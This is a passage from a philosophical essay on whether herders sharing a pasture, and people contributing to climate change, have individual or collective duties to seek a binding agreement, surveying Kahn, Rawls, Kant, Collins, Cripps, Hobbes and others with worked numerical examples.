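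Two less typical people are useful to keep in mind. Suppose that one of the ten herders is a rancher who adds six cows while the other nine add one each. The fifteen cows bring in 15 and do 30 worth of damage, which the herders share equally, at 3 each. The neighbours end at −2, but the rancher ends at 6 − 3 = +3. She would get 0 if nobody added cows, so the ruin of the pasture is not a tragedy for her. The other is a schoolteacher who owns no animals and does not need the grass. All ten herders trust her, and she could probably get them to accept a quota if she gave up a few evenings.

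### The common good

The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn writes in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* that Johnson bases the duty on an "imperfect" general obligation to promote the common good. An imperfect obligation leaves people some freedom to choose when and how they fulfil it.

An agreement to add no cows would leave the ten herders better off by 15 in total, so it would promote the common good. But so would a new clinic. The rancher could say that she has done her part by giving generously to the clinic. The schoolteacher could say the same, and on Johnson's ground her excuse is no better than the rancher's. She may even have to do more than the rancher, because she would be better at seeking an agreement. Yet most people will feel that the pasture is the rancher's problem in a way that it isn't the schoolteacher's.

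### Precautions against harm

Kahn accepts Johnson's argument but thinks that the duty not to harm others gives users of a commons a further reason to seek agreement. She calls an aggregate harm *essentially aggregative* if it is more than the sum of the harms the acts do separately. Hunting a species to extinction is an example. Kahn points out that even if each killing is wrong in itself, the loss of the species is a further harm that the killings cause only in combination.

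It is hard to hold anyone responsible for the ruin of a pasture, because no herder intends it and the herders do not act as a group. Kahn therefore asks what each herder should do beforehand.

Kahn starts from a general duty not to contribute to harm. Much of what people do in a modern society adds a little to some aggregate harm, and some of it also does good, such as buying goods made in poor countries. She therefore proposes a duty to make *reasonable efforts* not to contribute, rather than a flat prohibition. The only certain way for a herder to avoid contributing is to take all her animals off the pasture. But the herders in Kahn's example have no other income, so this would leave her as badly off as the ruin of the pasture would, and it is unreasonable to demand it.

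But a duty not to harm can also require precautions. People may put on a firework display if they first take steps to protect the crowd. Kahn argues that the equivalent step for a herder is to try to set up an agreement, with some way to assure everyone that the others will keep it. If she succeeds, she can keep grazing her animals without helping to destroy the grass. She may fail, as with any precaution, but trying reduces the risk, usually without asking too much of her.

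Kahn's argument implies that the rancher has a duty concerning this pasture in particular. The rancher cannot make up for ignoring the pasture by giving money to the clinic, just as someone who puts on fireworks cannot make up for a missing safety barrier by giving money to a burns unit. The schoolteacher has no animals on the pasture, so has nothing to take precautions against. The argument should also appeal to people who believe that we must not harm others but deny that we must promote their good.

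One weakness of the comparison with fireworks is that a stray rocket can injure somebody by itself, whereas one herder's cow may make no difference. To show that the herder must take precautions, Kahn needs to assume either that each cow carries some risk of harm or that contributing to harm matters even when it changes nothing, and philosophers dispute both claims. The rancher is an easy case because her six cows do 12 of the 30 units of damage, but a single motorist is a much harder one.

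Kahn later argued, in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023), that people also have a duty of restraint when a serious harm is imminent, an agreement would come too late and enough restraint could still prevent the harm. She places this duty on everyone whose acts would help to cause the harm. In her example, twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C, and the three chemicals together produce a gas that kills six people. If only the smallest group that could prevent the deaths had to stop, as Parfit's test implies, the whole burden would fall on the twenty who release A, and the six would still die if even one of those twenty carried on.

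She is less definite about who must *organise*. She prefers agreements enforced by governments in the long run, but leaves open whether the duty to bring them about falls on contributors, those who benefit, those able to help, or everybody. If it falls on those able to help, the schoolteacher has it too.

### Just arrangements

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone has a "natural duty" to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The duty also requires people "to further just arrangements not yet established", at least when this is possible "without too much cost to ourselves". It is natural in that it does not depend on anything a person has promised or done, so a herder has it even if she never agreed to join a grazing association.

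In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron (1993) supports Rawls with a real case. In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, and French officials then hindered New Zealand's investigation. The officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws and had probably gained nothing from them, but many people would say they were wrong to obstruct its courts. Waldron infers that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere. Only *insiders*, whose claims an institution exists to settle, must also accept its decisions. If the village had a fair grazing association, the rancher would have to obey it, while the schoolteacher would only have to avoid sabotaging it.

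While there is no association, the herders have only the part of Rawls's duty that tells people to help create just arrangements when they would lose little by doing so. This part seems to cover the schoolteacher too, since Rawls does not restrict it to arrangements that will apply to the person who helps. A few evenings of meetings are not too much to ask of her or the rancher, but the rancher will also lose 3 if the meetings succeed. If that loss excuses the rancher, the people who profit most from the lack of rules have the least duty to create them. It would be more sensible to count only the loss of things she could keep under just rules, and those might not include grass for six extra cows.

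Other people's inaction can also weaken the duty. In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini imagines a British shopkeeper who would have to delay refurbishing his shop to pay his fair share towards a social reform. If about 70 per cent of the population will do nothing and the reform needs a critical mass of supporters, his money will achieve nothing, and Valentini thinks that justice does not require him to spend it. He is excused only if he can be virtually certain that his efforts would be pointless. If he merely has doubts, he should show that he is willing to help, because if everyone stays silent, they might all conclude that nobody else is willing.

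Valentini also thinks that justice usually requires no more than a fair share of the work. If three herders refuse to help organise, the other seven may have a duty of beneficence to do extra. People can demand, and sometimes enforce, what others owe them as a matter of justice, but they cannot demand beneficence and should be grateful for it. On this view, the villagers could complain about the three who refused, but not about a fourth who did only her fair share.

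Rawls supported his natural duties by arguing that people would choose them if they had to agree on principles without knowing their own place in society. Klosko, in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, finds these arguments "sketchy" and unsatisfactory. Waldron's case does not supply the missing support, because people who agree that it is wrong to obstruct an existing court may still doubt that anyone has a duty to create one.

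### Leaving the state of nature

Kant's version of the duty applies however burdensome it is. In *The Science of Right*, he holds that people who cannot avoid wronging one another must enter a state in which each person's possessions are secure against everyone else. Until then, they are in a "state of nature", with no common authority over them.

Kant's argument applies even if nobody is greedy. In a passage Waldron quotes, Kant writes that even among good-natured and righteous people, each would have "his own right to do what seems just and good to him". Suppose one herder sincerely believes that her family's long use of the upper slope makes it hers, and another sincerely believes that nobody can own part of a common. If either imposes her view, she subjects the other to her private judgement, however honest she is.

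In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) identifies three defects in the herders' situation. A herder cannot bind the others by declaring that something is hers. She has no assurance that they will respect her rights. When they disagree about how a rule applies to a case, nobody has the authority to decide. A legislature, an executive and a court remedy these defects respectively. In *The Postulate of Public Right*, Capps and Rivers (2024) emphasise that Kant treats the need for a civil condition as a postulate of practical reason. The duty therefore does not depend on a prediction that the herders will be richer or safer.

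Kant thinks that one party may compel another to join. In his view, a right includes permission to use force against those who violate it, because force that stops someone from hindering freedom protects freedom. So anyone who claims a thing must be allowed to compel those who dispute the claim to enter a civil constitution with her. A herder may force her neighbours only into an arrangement run by a common authority whose decisions also bind her, and she may not force her own quota on them. The rancher could not refuse to join merely because she is doing well without rules.

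The duty is strict, but it holds only between people whose claims may conflict. The rancher could escape it by moving her herd to land that nobody else uses. The schoolteacher claims none of the grass and so is not a party to the dispute. On Waldron's reading, people should first reach agreement with their near neighbours, then extend the arrangement as conflicts spread. Everyone uses the atmosphere, so the duty to agree on its use holds between all people.

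Kant's permission to use force is harder to apply to real commons. Most herders already live under a state, so they should take their dispute to its courts and legislature instead of coercing one another. Governments that share an atmosphere have no such authority above them, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant denied that states may force one another into a common constitution, because each already has a lawful order of its own.

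### Mutual advantage

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a less demanding account of why people cooperate. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he describes two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. They can easily learn each other's intentions, and each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. Suppose the work costs 6 in total and a dry meadow is worth 5 to each of them. If they share the work, each gains 5 − 3 = 2, and a neighbour who drops out gets nothing. Neither has any reason to cheat, so they face an assurance problem and need only trust each other.

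Hume thought that a thousand people could not manage a shared project, because each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. His solution was government, which gives a few officials a direct interest in getting such projects done.

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to show that self-interested people can have reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. He contrasts a "straightforward maximiser", who breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by it, with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser is in a person's own interest, because people can often tell what someone is like and will not make agreements with a likely cheat.

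Suppose that nine of the ten herders on the original pasture, where each can add one cow, are constrained maximisers. If the tenth is one too, they all hold back and her payoff is 0. If she is a straightforward maximiser and deceives them, she gets 0.8. If they see through her, there is no agreement, everyone adds a cow and she gets −1. Cheating therefore leaves her better off on average only if they see through her less than four times in nine. They would probably see through her more often than that in a village where everyone knows everyone, but probably not among a million strangers.

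An ordinary herder has an excellent reason to seek this agreement, since it would raise her result from −1 to 0. It is less clear that she owes it to anyone to seek it. If she doesn't bother to attend the meeting, her neighbours may call her foolish, but it is hard to see how she has wronged them just by neglecting her own interest.

People who would not gain from an agreement do not even have that reason to seek one. The rancher would lose 3 if the herders agreed to add no cows. Her nine neighbours would gain 2 each, or 18 in total, so they could afford to pay her. If each gave her 0.5, she would end at 4.5 and they would end at −0.5 instead of −2. Judged by mutual advantage, the people whose pasture she is ruining should pay her to stop. The schoolteacher would want a fee too. People not yet born cannot offer anything in return for a healthy pasture, and Gauthier accepted that they fall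 outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

### The rancher and the schoolteacher

Each ground comes with its own excuse, and the excuses explain most of the differences between the two.

| Ground | The rancher | The schoolteacher | An excuse that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Common good** | Has the duty | Has the duty | "I am doing enough good elsewhere" |
| **Not harming** | Has the duty | Does not have it | "I have taken my animals off the pasture" |
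| **Justice** | Has the duty | Has the duty | "It would cost me too much", or "It is certain to fail" |
| **Common authority** | Has the duty, and others may compel her | Does not have it | "I make no claim that conflicts with yours" |
| **Mutual advantage** | Has a reason only if the others pay her | Has a reason only if the others pay her | "I would gain nothing" |

These grounds are compatible, and all five give an ordinary herder a reason to seek an agreement, because she adds to the damage, lives beside the people she harms and would gain from a quota. The choice of ground matters more for people like the schoolteacher, who has done nothing to the pasture. If the herders all refuse to meet, she may still have to call them together for the sake of justice or the common good.

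It also affects who should bear the rancher's loss. Her neighbours may decide to pay her, because a quota is worth more to them than 0.5 each. But if she already owes them her cooperation, as Kahn's and Kant's arguments imply, she wrongs them by charging for it.

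## Can people who are not organised have a duty together?

Kahn, Kant and the others assign the duty to seek an agreement to each herder individually. But one herder cannot make an agreement alone, just as her one cow cannot ruin the pasture, so it seems more natural to say that *the herders* ought to agree on a limit. However, ten people who have never met to discuss the pasture are an unorganised group. They have no shared procedure for deciding or acting as one, so it is unclear how they could have a duty as a group.

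### Strangers on a train

The American philosopher Virginia Held raised the problem in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970). In her example, several strangers are sitting in a subway carriage when one of them starts to beat another. Together the rest could overpower him, but they only watch, and the victim dies. Held thinks we can blame the onlookers as a group. Warner (2021), in *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass*, quotes her as arguing that "a random collection of individuals may be held responsible for not taking collective action".

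Held limits this to cases in which any reasonable person could see what the group should do. In another of her examples, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him until it is too late. No plan was obviously right, so we cannot blame them for not carrying one out, but Held thinks we may blame them for not forming a group that could choose one. Herders who disagree about how many cows the pasture can carry are in a similar position. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* similarly argues that strangers who fail to team up can be blameworthy if they know what they should do together.

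The obvious objection is that each passenger did something wrong on his own, because he could have stood up and shouted to the others to help him hold the attacker. If that explains why we blame the passengers, saying that the group also failed adds nothing. Blaming the group may even be unfair, because the group would include a passenger who did stand up and shout but was ignored by everyone else.

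### Only organised groups

The philosopher Stephanie Collins develops this objection into a theory. In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, she divides groups into three types. A *collective*, such as a university, has a decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A *coalition*, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members are known to share a goal. Any other set of people, such as humankind, is a *combination*. She argues that only collectives can have duties.

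Collins starts by distinguishing fulfilling a duty from merely behaving as it requires. Someone who fulfils a duty deserves praise, which means she acted for the reasons that made the act right, and Collins thinks this takes a decision. Anything that can never make a decision can therefore never fulfil a duty, and so has none. This would explain why dogs and babies have no duties, but it would also mean that ten unorganised herders have none as a group.

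Collins thinks that when we say humankind must end the fossil fuel industry, we should mean that each person has a *coordination duty*, a duty to act in response to the others in order to bring that about. Sometimes people can respond to each other directly. When they need to organise first, each has a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, which will then have a duty of its own. Collins (2013) calls this a *collectivisation duty* in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*. The herders would become a collective in as little as one evening if they all committed themselves to settling the matter by discussion, each had a say, and each could act for the group in carrying out the decision.

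Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, answers with an example. A stranger on a beach sees a swimmer in trouble and starts wading towards her. Others follow, each coordinating with the people next to them, until they form a human chain and pull her out. Nobody has committed to a decision-making procedure, but the group seems to have rescued her for the right reasons. In a loose sense of the word, the group made a decision. Even if it made none in a strict sense, people can fulfil duties without decisions, as when a poor woman returns a stranger's wallet without it ever occurring to her to keep it.

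In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins replies that a decision is part of a mental life, along with beliefs and intentions, and that the people in the chain have no mental life as a group. She thinks the woman with the wallet deserves moral praise only if earlier decisions helped make her the kind of person who would not take it. Her reply seems right about the chain, but it matters less to the dispute than it might appear, because on both views everyone on the beach had a duty to help. The views differ more when each person has good reason to expect the others to do nothing.

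### Two people who both do their best

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) gives the clearest example. Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. They both want only the best total result, which depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If Whiff alone had pushed, the result would have been 0 instead of 6, and the same is true of Poof. If both had pushed, the result would have been 10. Both outcomes are stable, because neither man can improve the result by changing only his own choice. So in either outcome, both men satisfy act utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever has the best consequences.

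A rule that both must always push does not solve the problem, because Whiff would then have to push even when Poof was not going to, and the result would be 0. Regan argues that no theory about acts alone can solve it. Under such a theory, Whiff may hold back if Poof does, and Poof may hold back if Whiff does, so neither acts wrongly when both hold back.

His solution is to include how people go about choosing. Each should cooperate, with whoever else is cooperating, to produce the best results possible given what everyone else does. This involves five steps:

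1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort with anyone else who is ready.
2. Find out who those people are.
3. Find out what the rest will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing, given what the rest will do.
5. Do your part in it.

The ten herders face this problem on the pasture that can carry five extra cows, where a sixth makes every herder lose 2. With all ten cows out, the herders gain 10 and lose 20, for a total of −10. If one herder takes her cow back, the grass is still ruined and the total falls to −11. If five do so, the grass survives and the total rises to +5. But if only four do so, the total falls to −14, so a herder who takes her cow back because she wrongly expects a neighbour to do the same can make things worse. If eight take their cows back, the total is only +2, so the herders also need some way to choose which five will do it.

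Regan's theory therefore gives people little help when they cannot tell who else is willing to cooperate. Whiff would have to guess, and pushing would be the better bet only if he thought Poof was more than 37.5 per cent likely to push. A nod between them would be enough, because they want the same outcome. Real herders want different outcomes, and one who wanted more grass for her own cow might nod and then leave the cow on the pasture. Herders therefore cannot find out who will cooperate just by asking, which is one reason for the monitoring that Ostrom found on lasting commons.

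### Reasoning as "we"

Whiff gets stuck because he asks what *he* should do, and the answer depends on what Poof will do. If he asks what *they* should do, the answer is easy. They should both push, so his part is to push. Philosophers call this "we-reasoning".

In *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), Anne Schwenkenbecher bases joint duties on people's ability to reason as "we". On her view, people in a position to reason this way can hold a single duty jointly, even if they have no procedure for making decisions. She thinks they should reason this way only in some cases, and Collins quotes her rule that people should do so "when the collective option is their best (moral) bet given the evidence".

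In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher describes a ride with two friends, Jane and Alice, during which Jane had a bad fall. The other two stopped at once, and it was soon clear that one of them should tend to Jane while the other minded the horses. Schwenkenbecher thinks that what people know matters more here than whether we classify them as a coalition or a collective.

Collins objects that reasoning from a group's point of view does not give the group a duty. She could reason from her dog's point of view about what it ought to do, and the dog would still have no duties. Schwenkenbecher could answer that every member of the group can reason about their part in a plan, whereas a dog cannot.

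A more serious problem is that Whiff's "best bet" still depends on Poof. If Poof asks only what he himself should do and decides not to push, Whiff's we-reasoning will lead him to push alone, and they will get 0. There was hardly any such doubt on the trail, because Alice was obviously going to help Jane. But as Collins points out, with climate change or poverty, many people have kept pursuing a comfortable life, and it is reasonable to expect them to continue. The evidence for we-reasoning is then weak, and so is the case for a joint duty, even though cooperation is needed just as much.

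### What people would do if they cared enough

The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson tries to avoid this dependence on what others are likely to do. In his *On individual and shared obligations*, some teenagers chase a cat up a tree, and it takes two of them to put up the ladder. One girl is willing to help, but the others refuse. She has no duty of her own to get the cat down, because she can't do it alone. Björnsson thinks she may still *share* a duty to do so with the others. If she had been there alone, there would have been nobody to share it with.

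He holds that people have a duty to do something together when it is morally important and would reliably happen if they all cared as much as morality can demand. The group does not need a mind of its own, as long as its members are capable of caring. They may not even need to coordinate. For example, if each teenager on a street cares enough about a sleeping neighbour to talk quietly, the street will be quiet.

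The theory is less helpful in the case of Whiff and Poof. They might both care as much as anyone could and still end up with 6, because each doubts that the other will push. They lack information, so on Björnsson's account they seem to have no shared duty to push. This may be the right result, since he is describing duties that people are to blame for breaking, and blaming either man would be harsh. If they could talk, however, they would share a duty to find out each other's plans, because people who cared enough would talk.

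When millions of people are involved, Björnsson has to explain why someone who cares about the climate would act even though her own effect is so small. He relies mainly on expected effects. Suppose someone can decide whether to expose a town to a chemical that raises the risk of lung cancer from 50 to 52 per cent for about 200 residents with a certain gene. Exposure would cause four extra deaths on average, though nobody could ever tell which deaths it had caused. We would still expect anyone who cared about the residents to prevent the exposure.

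Björnsson mentions an objection in a footnote. Some philosophers care about the climate but believe that their own emissions do no harm. If enough people reasoned like them, emissions would not fall even if everyone cared about the climate, and on his definition there would be no shared duty to cut them. He could reply that caring properly includes caring about expected harm, or he could add a requirement that people be rational. Both replies make the shared duty depend on whether single contributions matter, a dispute we might have expected a shared duty to avoid. But he wants to show only that activists who say "we must stop this" have a coherent view, not that they are right. Cripps's *Individuals, society and the world* goes further and defends a collective duty to set up a global institution to tackle climate change.

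### When everybody waits for someone else

Suppose that all ten herders would accept a quota, and one invitation would bring them all to a meeting in the village hall, but nobody sends it and the pasture is ruined. We can explain what went wrong without a shared duty, because each herder failed in a duty of her own. Any of them could have sent the invitation with almost no effort, and it is no excuse that the other nine could have sent it instead.

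The case is harder if the herders would ignore a call from one neighbour but respond to a call from three. A herder who speaks up while the others stay silent achieves nothing and looks foolish. If all ten stay silent, each is in Whiff's position and can truthfully say that speaking up would have been pointless.

Collins can still criticise the herders. Her coordination duties include telling others, when this is not too burdensome, that you will do your part if they do theirs. A herder could have mentioned the idea to two friends before saying anything in public. But suppose each herder had good evidence that even her friends would not be interested. Collins (2019) holds that members of a combination should do the best they can given what they believe the others will do, and the best each herder could do was stay silent. The pasture would then be lost, although all ten wanted to save it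 and nobody did anything wrong.

Held, Schwenkenbecher and Björnsson want to allow the verdict that the herders failed together. Parfit judged acts as a set for a similar reason. Hormio (2017) takes an intermediate position in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, denying that unorganised groups can have obligations but holding that their members can sometimes be to blame after the harm has happened.

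Whether the herders failed together seems to depend on why each was so pessimistic. If their only evidence was that nobody had ever mentioned a quota, each should have asked, and we can say so without giving the group a duty. If they had asked and misunderstood each other's answers, it is hard to see what blaming them as a group would add. The idea of a shared duty is more useful before they fail. A herder who tells her neighbours "we ought to limit our cows" is proposing something they can do, whereas "I ought to" would be false if she could do nothing alone. She still needs something like Collins's theory to work out whom to approach first.

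### Five people and a million people

Five people can usually find out who is willing to cooperate by asking each other, since they form only ten pairs. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all talk to each other. The companies that train the most capable AI models are much closer to the group of five because there are so few of them.

Group size matters most when a project needs everyone to take part. If each person is 90 per cent likely to take part, independently of the others, a group of five will succeed 59 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred about once in 38,000 attempts.

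Many large projects, however, can succeed without all of their members. If four-fifths of the group is enough, a group of five will succeed 92 per cent of the time, and a group of a million is practically certain to. But one person's choice is less likely to decide the result in the larger group. In the group of five, there is a 29 per cent chance that exactly three of the other four will take part, so that the fifth person's choice is decisive. In the group of a million, the chance that one person's choice is decisive is practically zero. So a large group may be able to solve its problem, and on Björnsson's view may share a duty to solve it, while each member has much less reason to think that the result depends on her.

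These figures also depend on the assumption that everyone knows how willing the others are. In practice people look to one another when deciding whether to act, and someone in a crowd of a million cannot tell by looking around whether 90 per cent are willing or only 50. She might learn this from an opinion poll, but a poll would not assure her that the willing will act, or settle what each of them should do. They will probably need an organisation for that.

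Many people who have not organised to act on the climate already belong to organised groups, for example as citizens of a state or employees of a company. Hormio argues that people's most important responsibility for the climate is the one they share as members of such groups. These groups can make decisions, but she thinks they will not act on the climate unless enough of their members push for it or another organised group forces them to.

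## What does the duty to seek an agreement require, and what are its limits?

A herder who accepts that she ought to help limit grazing still has to decide how. She could call a meeting and propose a quota. She could keep only the cows that a fair quota would allow her, as if one already existed. Or she could deal with the damage directly, by reseeding bare ground or giving hay to a neighbour whose animals are starving. In *Climate change and the moral agent*, the political theorist Elizabeth Cripps (2013) calls these promotional, mimicking and direct duties. She thinks promotional duties usually come first.

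### Promoting, mimicking and helping directly

Cripps derives all three from what she calls a "weakly collective" duty. In her view, people who have never organised can be responsible together for a serious harm if they could foresee that their actions would add up to it and that enough others were acting in the same way, and if each could have avoided contributing without a comparable loss. Someone belongs to the responsible group if she contributes more than the amount that would be harmless if everyone contributed it. Cripps holds that the members ought to organise to stop the harm, and she asks what each of them owes until they do.

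She also bases the collective duty on other grounds, such as a duty to prevent serious suffering when this requires little sacrifice. The most unusual is a duty to ourselves. While nobody organises, anyone who takes the harm seriously has to keep choosing between fighting it and looking after her own family and projects. If people acted together, they could spare one another that choice.

Cripps ranks promotion first because she expects it to be more effective, more efficient and fairer than acting alone. In one of her examples, a dam has burst above a crowded area. The bystanders could each pull a few victims from the water, or work together to repair the dam and rescue everyone. She thinks they clearly should work together.

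The ten herders' figures give a rough check on this ranking. If all ten add a cow, they lose a total of 10. If one herder holds back, the loss falls to 9, while a quota that everyone kept would reduce it to 0. Ignoring the few evenings it would take, promoting a quota therefore does more good than holding back alone if it raises the chance of a quota by more than one in ten. With a thousand herders and the same payoffs, holding back would still save 1 but a quota would save 1,000, so she would only need to raise the chance by more than one in a thousand.

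Freiman doubts that the futility of private restraint is a reason to prefer promotion, because, he argues, one person's political action is typically just as futile. If futility cancels the duty to cut emissions, it also cancels the duty to campaign, though he takes no side on whether it does. This is a good reply to those who, like Sinnott-Armstrong, think a single drive makes no difference but still want people to work for better laws. It does not refute the ranking of promotion above restraint, which depends on whether a person's influence shrinks faster than the group grows. One herder among ten can easily raise the chance of a quota by more than one in ten, but it is harder to say whether one citizen among a million can raise it by more than one in a million.

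According to *Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps 2020), a person should act with others who are already motivated, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice. She should work out which mix of efforts would succeed, see where her skills and influence fit, allow for the mistakes others are likely to make, and change course when the facts change. Suppose twenty people on the mainland want to rescue fifty islanders before a storm. One big boat is the best plan, but in some weather only small boats will work. If a woman's skills suit the big boat but nearly everyone is already working on it, she should prepare a small one. Similarly, if six herders are drafting quotas and nobody has measured how many cows the grass can support, a seventh should probably measure it.

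This takes a lot of information, and Cripps worries that gathering it could use up everything a person can reasonably give. She answers that people can rely on research by existing groups and settle for a rough estimate of where they would be useful.

### Leaving the group that does the harm

In *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, Placani (2024) accepts Cripps's account of collective responsibility but argues that it leads to a duty to cut one's own emissions. She imagines ten strangers in a subway car, each holding a strap. Unknown to them, the straps are tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. Each passenger adds too little weight to notice, but the combined pressure is harmful and growing. Placani thinks that once the passengers realise this, each should let go if she can, and that the same would be true with a billion passengers.

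Her argument relies on the fact that an unorganised group is nothing more than its members. If the members are doing the harm, she says, the first duty of each is to stop. Saying that their first duty is to build an organisation implies that somebody else is doing the harm. She therefore revises the dam example so that the bystanders are themselves tearing pieces out of the dam. They should stop before they do anything else.

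The revised dam is a fair correction, since most people who emit greenhouse gases are not bystanders. The straps example is less decisive. A passenger gives up almost nothing by letting go, and if she does so in silence while nine others hang on, she has done little for the victim. If she could reach the emergency brake only by holding on to her strap, surely she should hold on and pull the brake. The example supports a duty to stop contributing unless that would prevent her from doing something more useful. When it would, the example supports Cripps, who would let a campaigner keep some emissions if cutting them would hinder the campaign.

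Baatz, in *Reply to my Critics*, defends a similar duty on grounds of fairness. He holds that emitting is wrong if a person exceeds her fair share and contributes to a harmful activity, even if she makes no difference to the outcome. If three factories each release two units of poison into a river, and four units are enough to poison it, no single factory's share was needed. But each share would have been enough when combined with just one other, and Baatz counts this as a causal contribution. He thinks people must promote institutions to limit emissions and, because those institutions do not exist, must also limit their own emissions.

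### At least a vote

Maltais asks less of people than either Cripps or Baatz does. He thinks that as long as governments are unlikely to act in time, people need not make burdensome cuts to their own emissions or take on the more demanding kinds of advocacy, and that voting green is enough support for collective action.

Freiman's objection applies here too, but voting takes so little effort that its small chance of deciding an election may justify it. A more serious problem with the duty is that citizens can vote green only because somebody has already built a state, founded a party and put the climate on its programme. In a village with no council, herders can't vote on a quota until one of them calls a vote, so where institutions are missing, somebody has to do more than Maltais requires.

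### Willing, but not prey

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set the best-known limit on what people owe without an agreement. He argues that people who have no common power over them, and who each have reason to fear the rest, should try to make peace as far as they have hope of it. They should be ready to give up some freedom when others are ready too, keeping only as much as they would allow others. But someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin.

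Hobbes therefore says that the laws of nature always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), but not always in action (*in foro externo*). The inner duty requires "an unfeigned and constant endeavour", and a person who has enough security that others will comply but refuses to comply herself "seeketh not peace, but war".

The word "ruin" matters because it describes a herder whose children would go hungry if she alone took her cows off the pasture, but not one who would lose 0.8 out of a comfortable income. Hobbes might resist this distinction, because he also writes that nobody has a reason to give up a right if others will not. But his argument for this is that people need not destroy themselves, which does not apply to a small loss.

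A duty to act only if others do is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim to be waiting for the others. The philosopher Robert Goodin examines this excuse in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012). Suppose that two neighbours ought to lift a fallen tree off a road, and neither can lift it alone. A neighbour who is genuinely willing to help has an excuse if the other refuses. But if both are unwilling, neither has an excuse, even though each can truthfully say that lifting alone would have been useless.

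Suppose instead that both say "I will if you will." They would keep their word if both lifted the tree, but also if neither did. If they mean it, the only obstacle is that neither knows what the other will do, and they can remove it by talking. The herders could go further and draw up a quota that takes effect only when all ten have signed, so that nobody would risk anything by signing first. A herder who refused would have to show that she objected to the terms, or the others could conclude that she had never been willing to cooperate.

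Some efforts will probably fail even with willing partners. In *Non-ideal accessibility*, Holly Lawford-Smith argues that people are obliged to bring something about only if they would probably succeed by trying. More exactly, an outcome *S* is accessible to a person if the action *A* most likely to produce it gives it a probability above some threshold *z*:

max<sub>*A*</sub> *P*(*S* | *A*) > *z*

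The threshold falls as the stakes rise. Suppose a woman has a 40 per cent chance of finishing a marathon if she tries. If finishing would raise $1,000 for charity, the threshold might be 80 per cent, so she has no duty to try. If a kidnapper will torture and kill her four closest friends unless she finishes, the threshold might be 20 per cent, so she has a duty to try.

On this view, a herder with a 40 per cent chance of securing a quota might have a duty to secure one if the village would otherwise lose its livelihood, but not if it would lose only a little milk. A smaller chance may be enough to create a duty to *try*, since trying may take only a few evenings. Hobbes requires only that people try, and says that whoever sincerely endeavours to follow the laws of nature fulfils them.

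### Doing other people's share

If most herders do nothing about the quota, those who are trying may have to work harder. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, illustrates the general problem with six drowning children and three people who can swim. Each swimmer can save two children easily and a third with effort. One saves two, then sees that the other swimmers, Smith and Jones, intend to save nobody.

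The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that a person never has to do more than she would have to if everyone did their part, so the swimmer may stop at two. David Miller reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that responsibility for the remaining children stays with Smith and Jones. Most people will find this hard to accept when a third child is within reach. Anja Karnein agrees with Miller that the responsibility stays with Smith and Jones, but she thinks there is often a duty to take up the slack. She argues that what the swimmer owes the child is separate from what Smith and Jones owe the swimmer, so the swimmer must do the extra work even though it is unfair to her.

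Finley also thinks that the first swimmer should save the third child, and that Smith and Jones wrong both the children they leave in the water and the first swimmer, who has to do more. Jones could reply that his refusal added nothing to her burden, because if he alone had joined her, they would have needed to save three children each, and she was saving three anyway. Smith can say the same. Finley answers that each refusal helps produce the extra burden, just as each vote for the winner helps produce the victory even if the winner would have won without it.

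The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that a duty to take up slack would tempt people to leave the work to those with "tenderer consciences". Finley replies that we can *predict* that conscientious people will do all the work without thinking that only they *ought* to do it. Someone who relies on their help is still failing to do her own share. This reply settles who is to blame, but people may still be tempted to leave the work to others.

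Suppose that organising a quota takes twenty evenings. If all ten herders help, each gives two. If only four help, each would need to give five. On Murphy's view, the four may stop after two evenings each, even though that completes only eight of the twenty and leaves the village without a quota. On Karnein's, they should give all five unless that is too great a sacrifice. Cripps agrees that other people's failure to help can change what a person has to do, but not the most that anyone may ask of her. She adds that those who are willing should not permanently excuse the rest, and should try to persuade them or press for rules that bind them.

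The argument for taking up slack is less convincing when it concerns restraint. A swimmer who saves a third child has certainly saved a child, but if a herder removes a second cow because her neighbour will not remove his, somebody else's cow may eat the grass. The willing four also have less reason to take up slack if the herders harm only one another, because their sacrifices would mostly benefit neighbours who refused to help. Karnein's argument is about people outside the group who need help, like the children in the water or people not yet born.

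### How much is too much?

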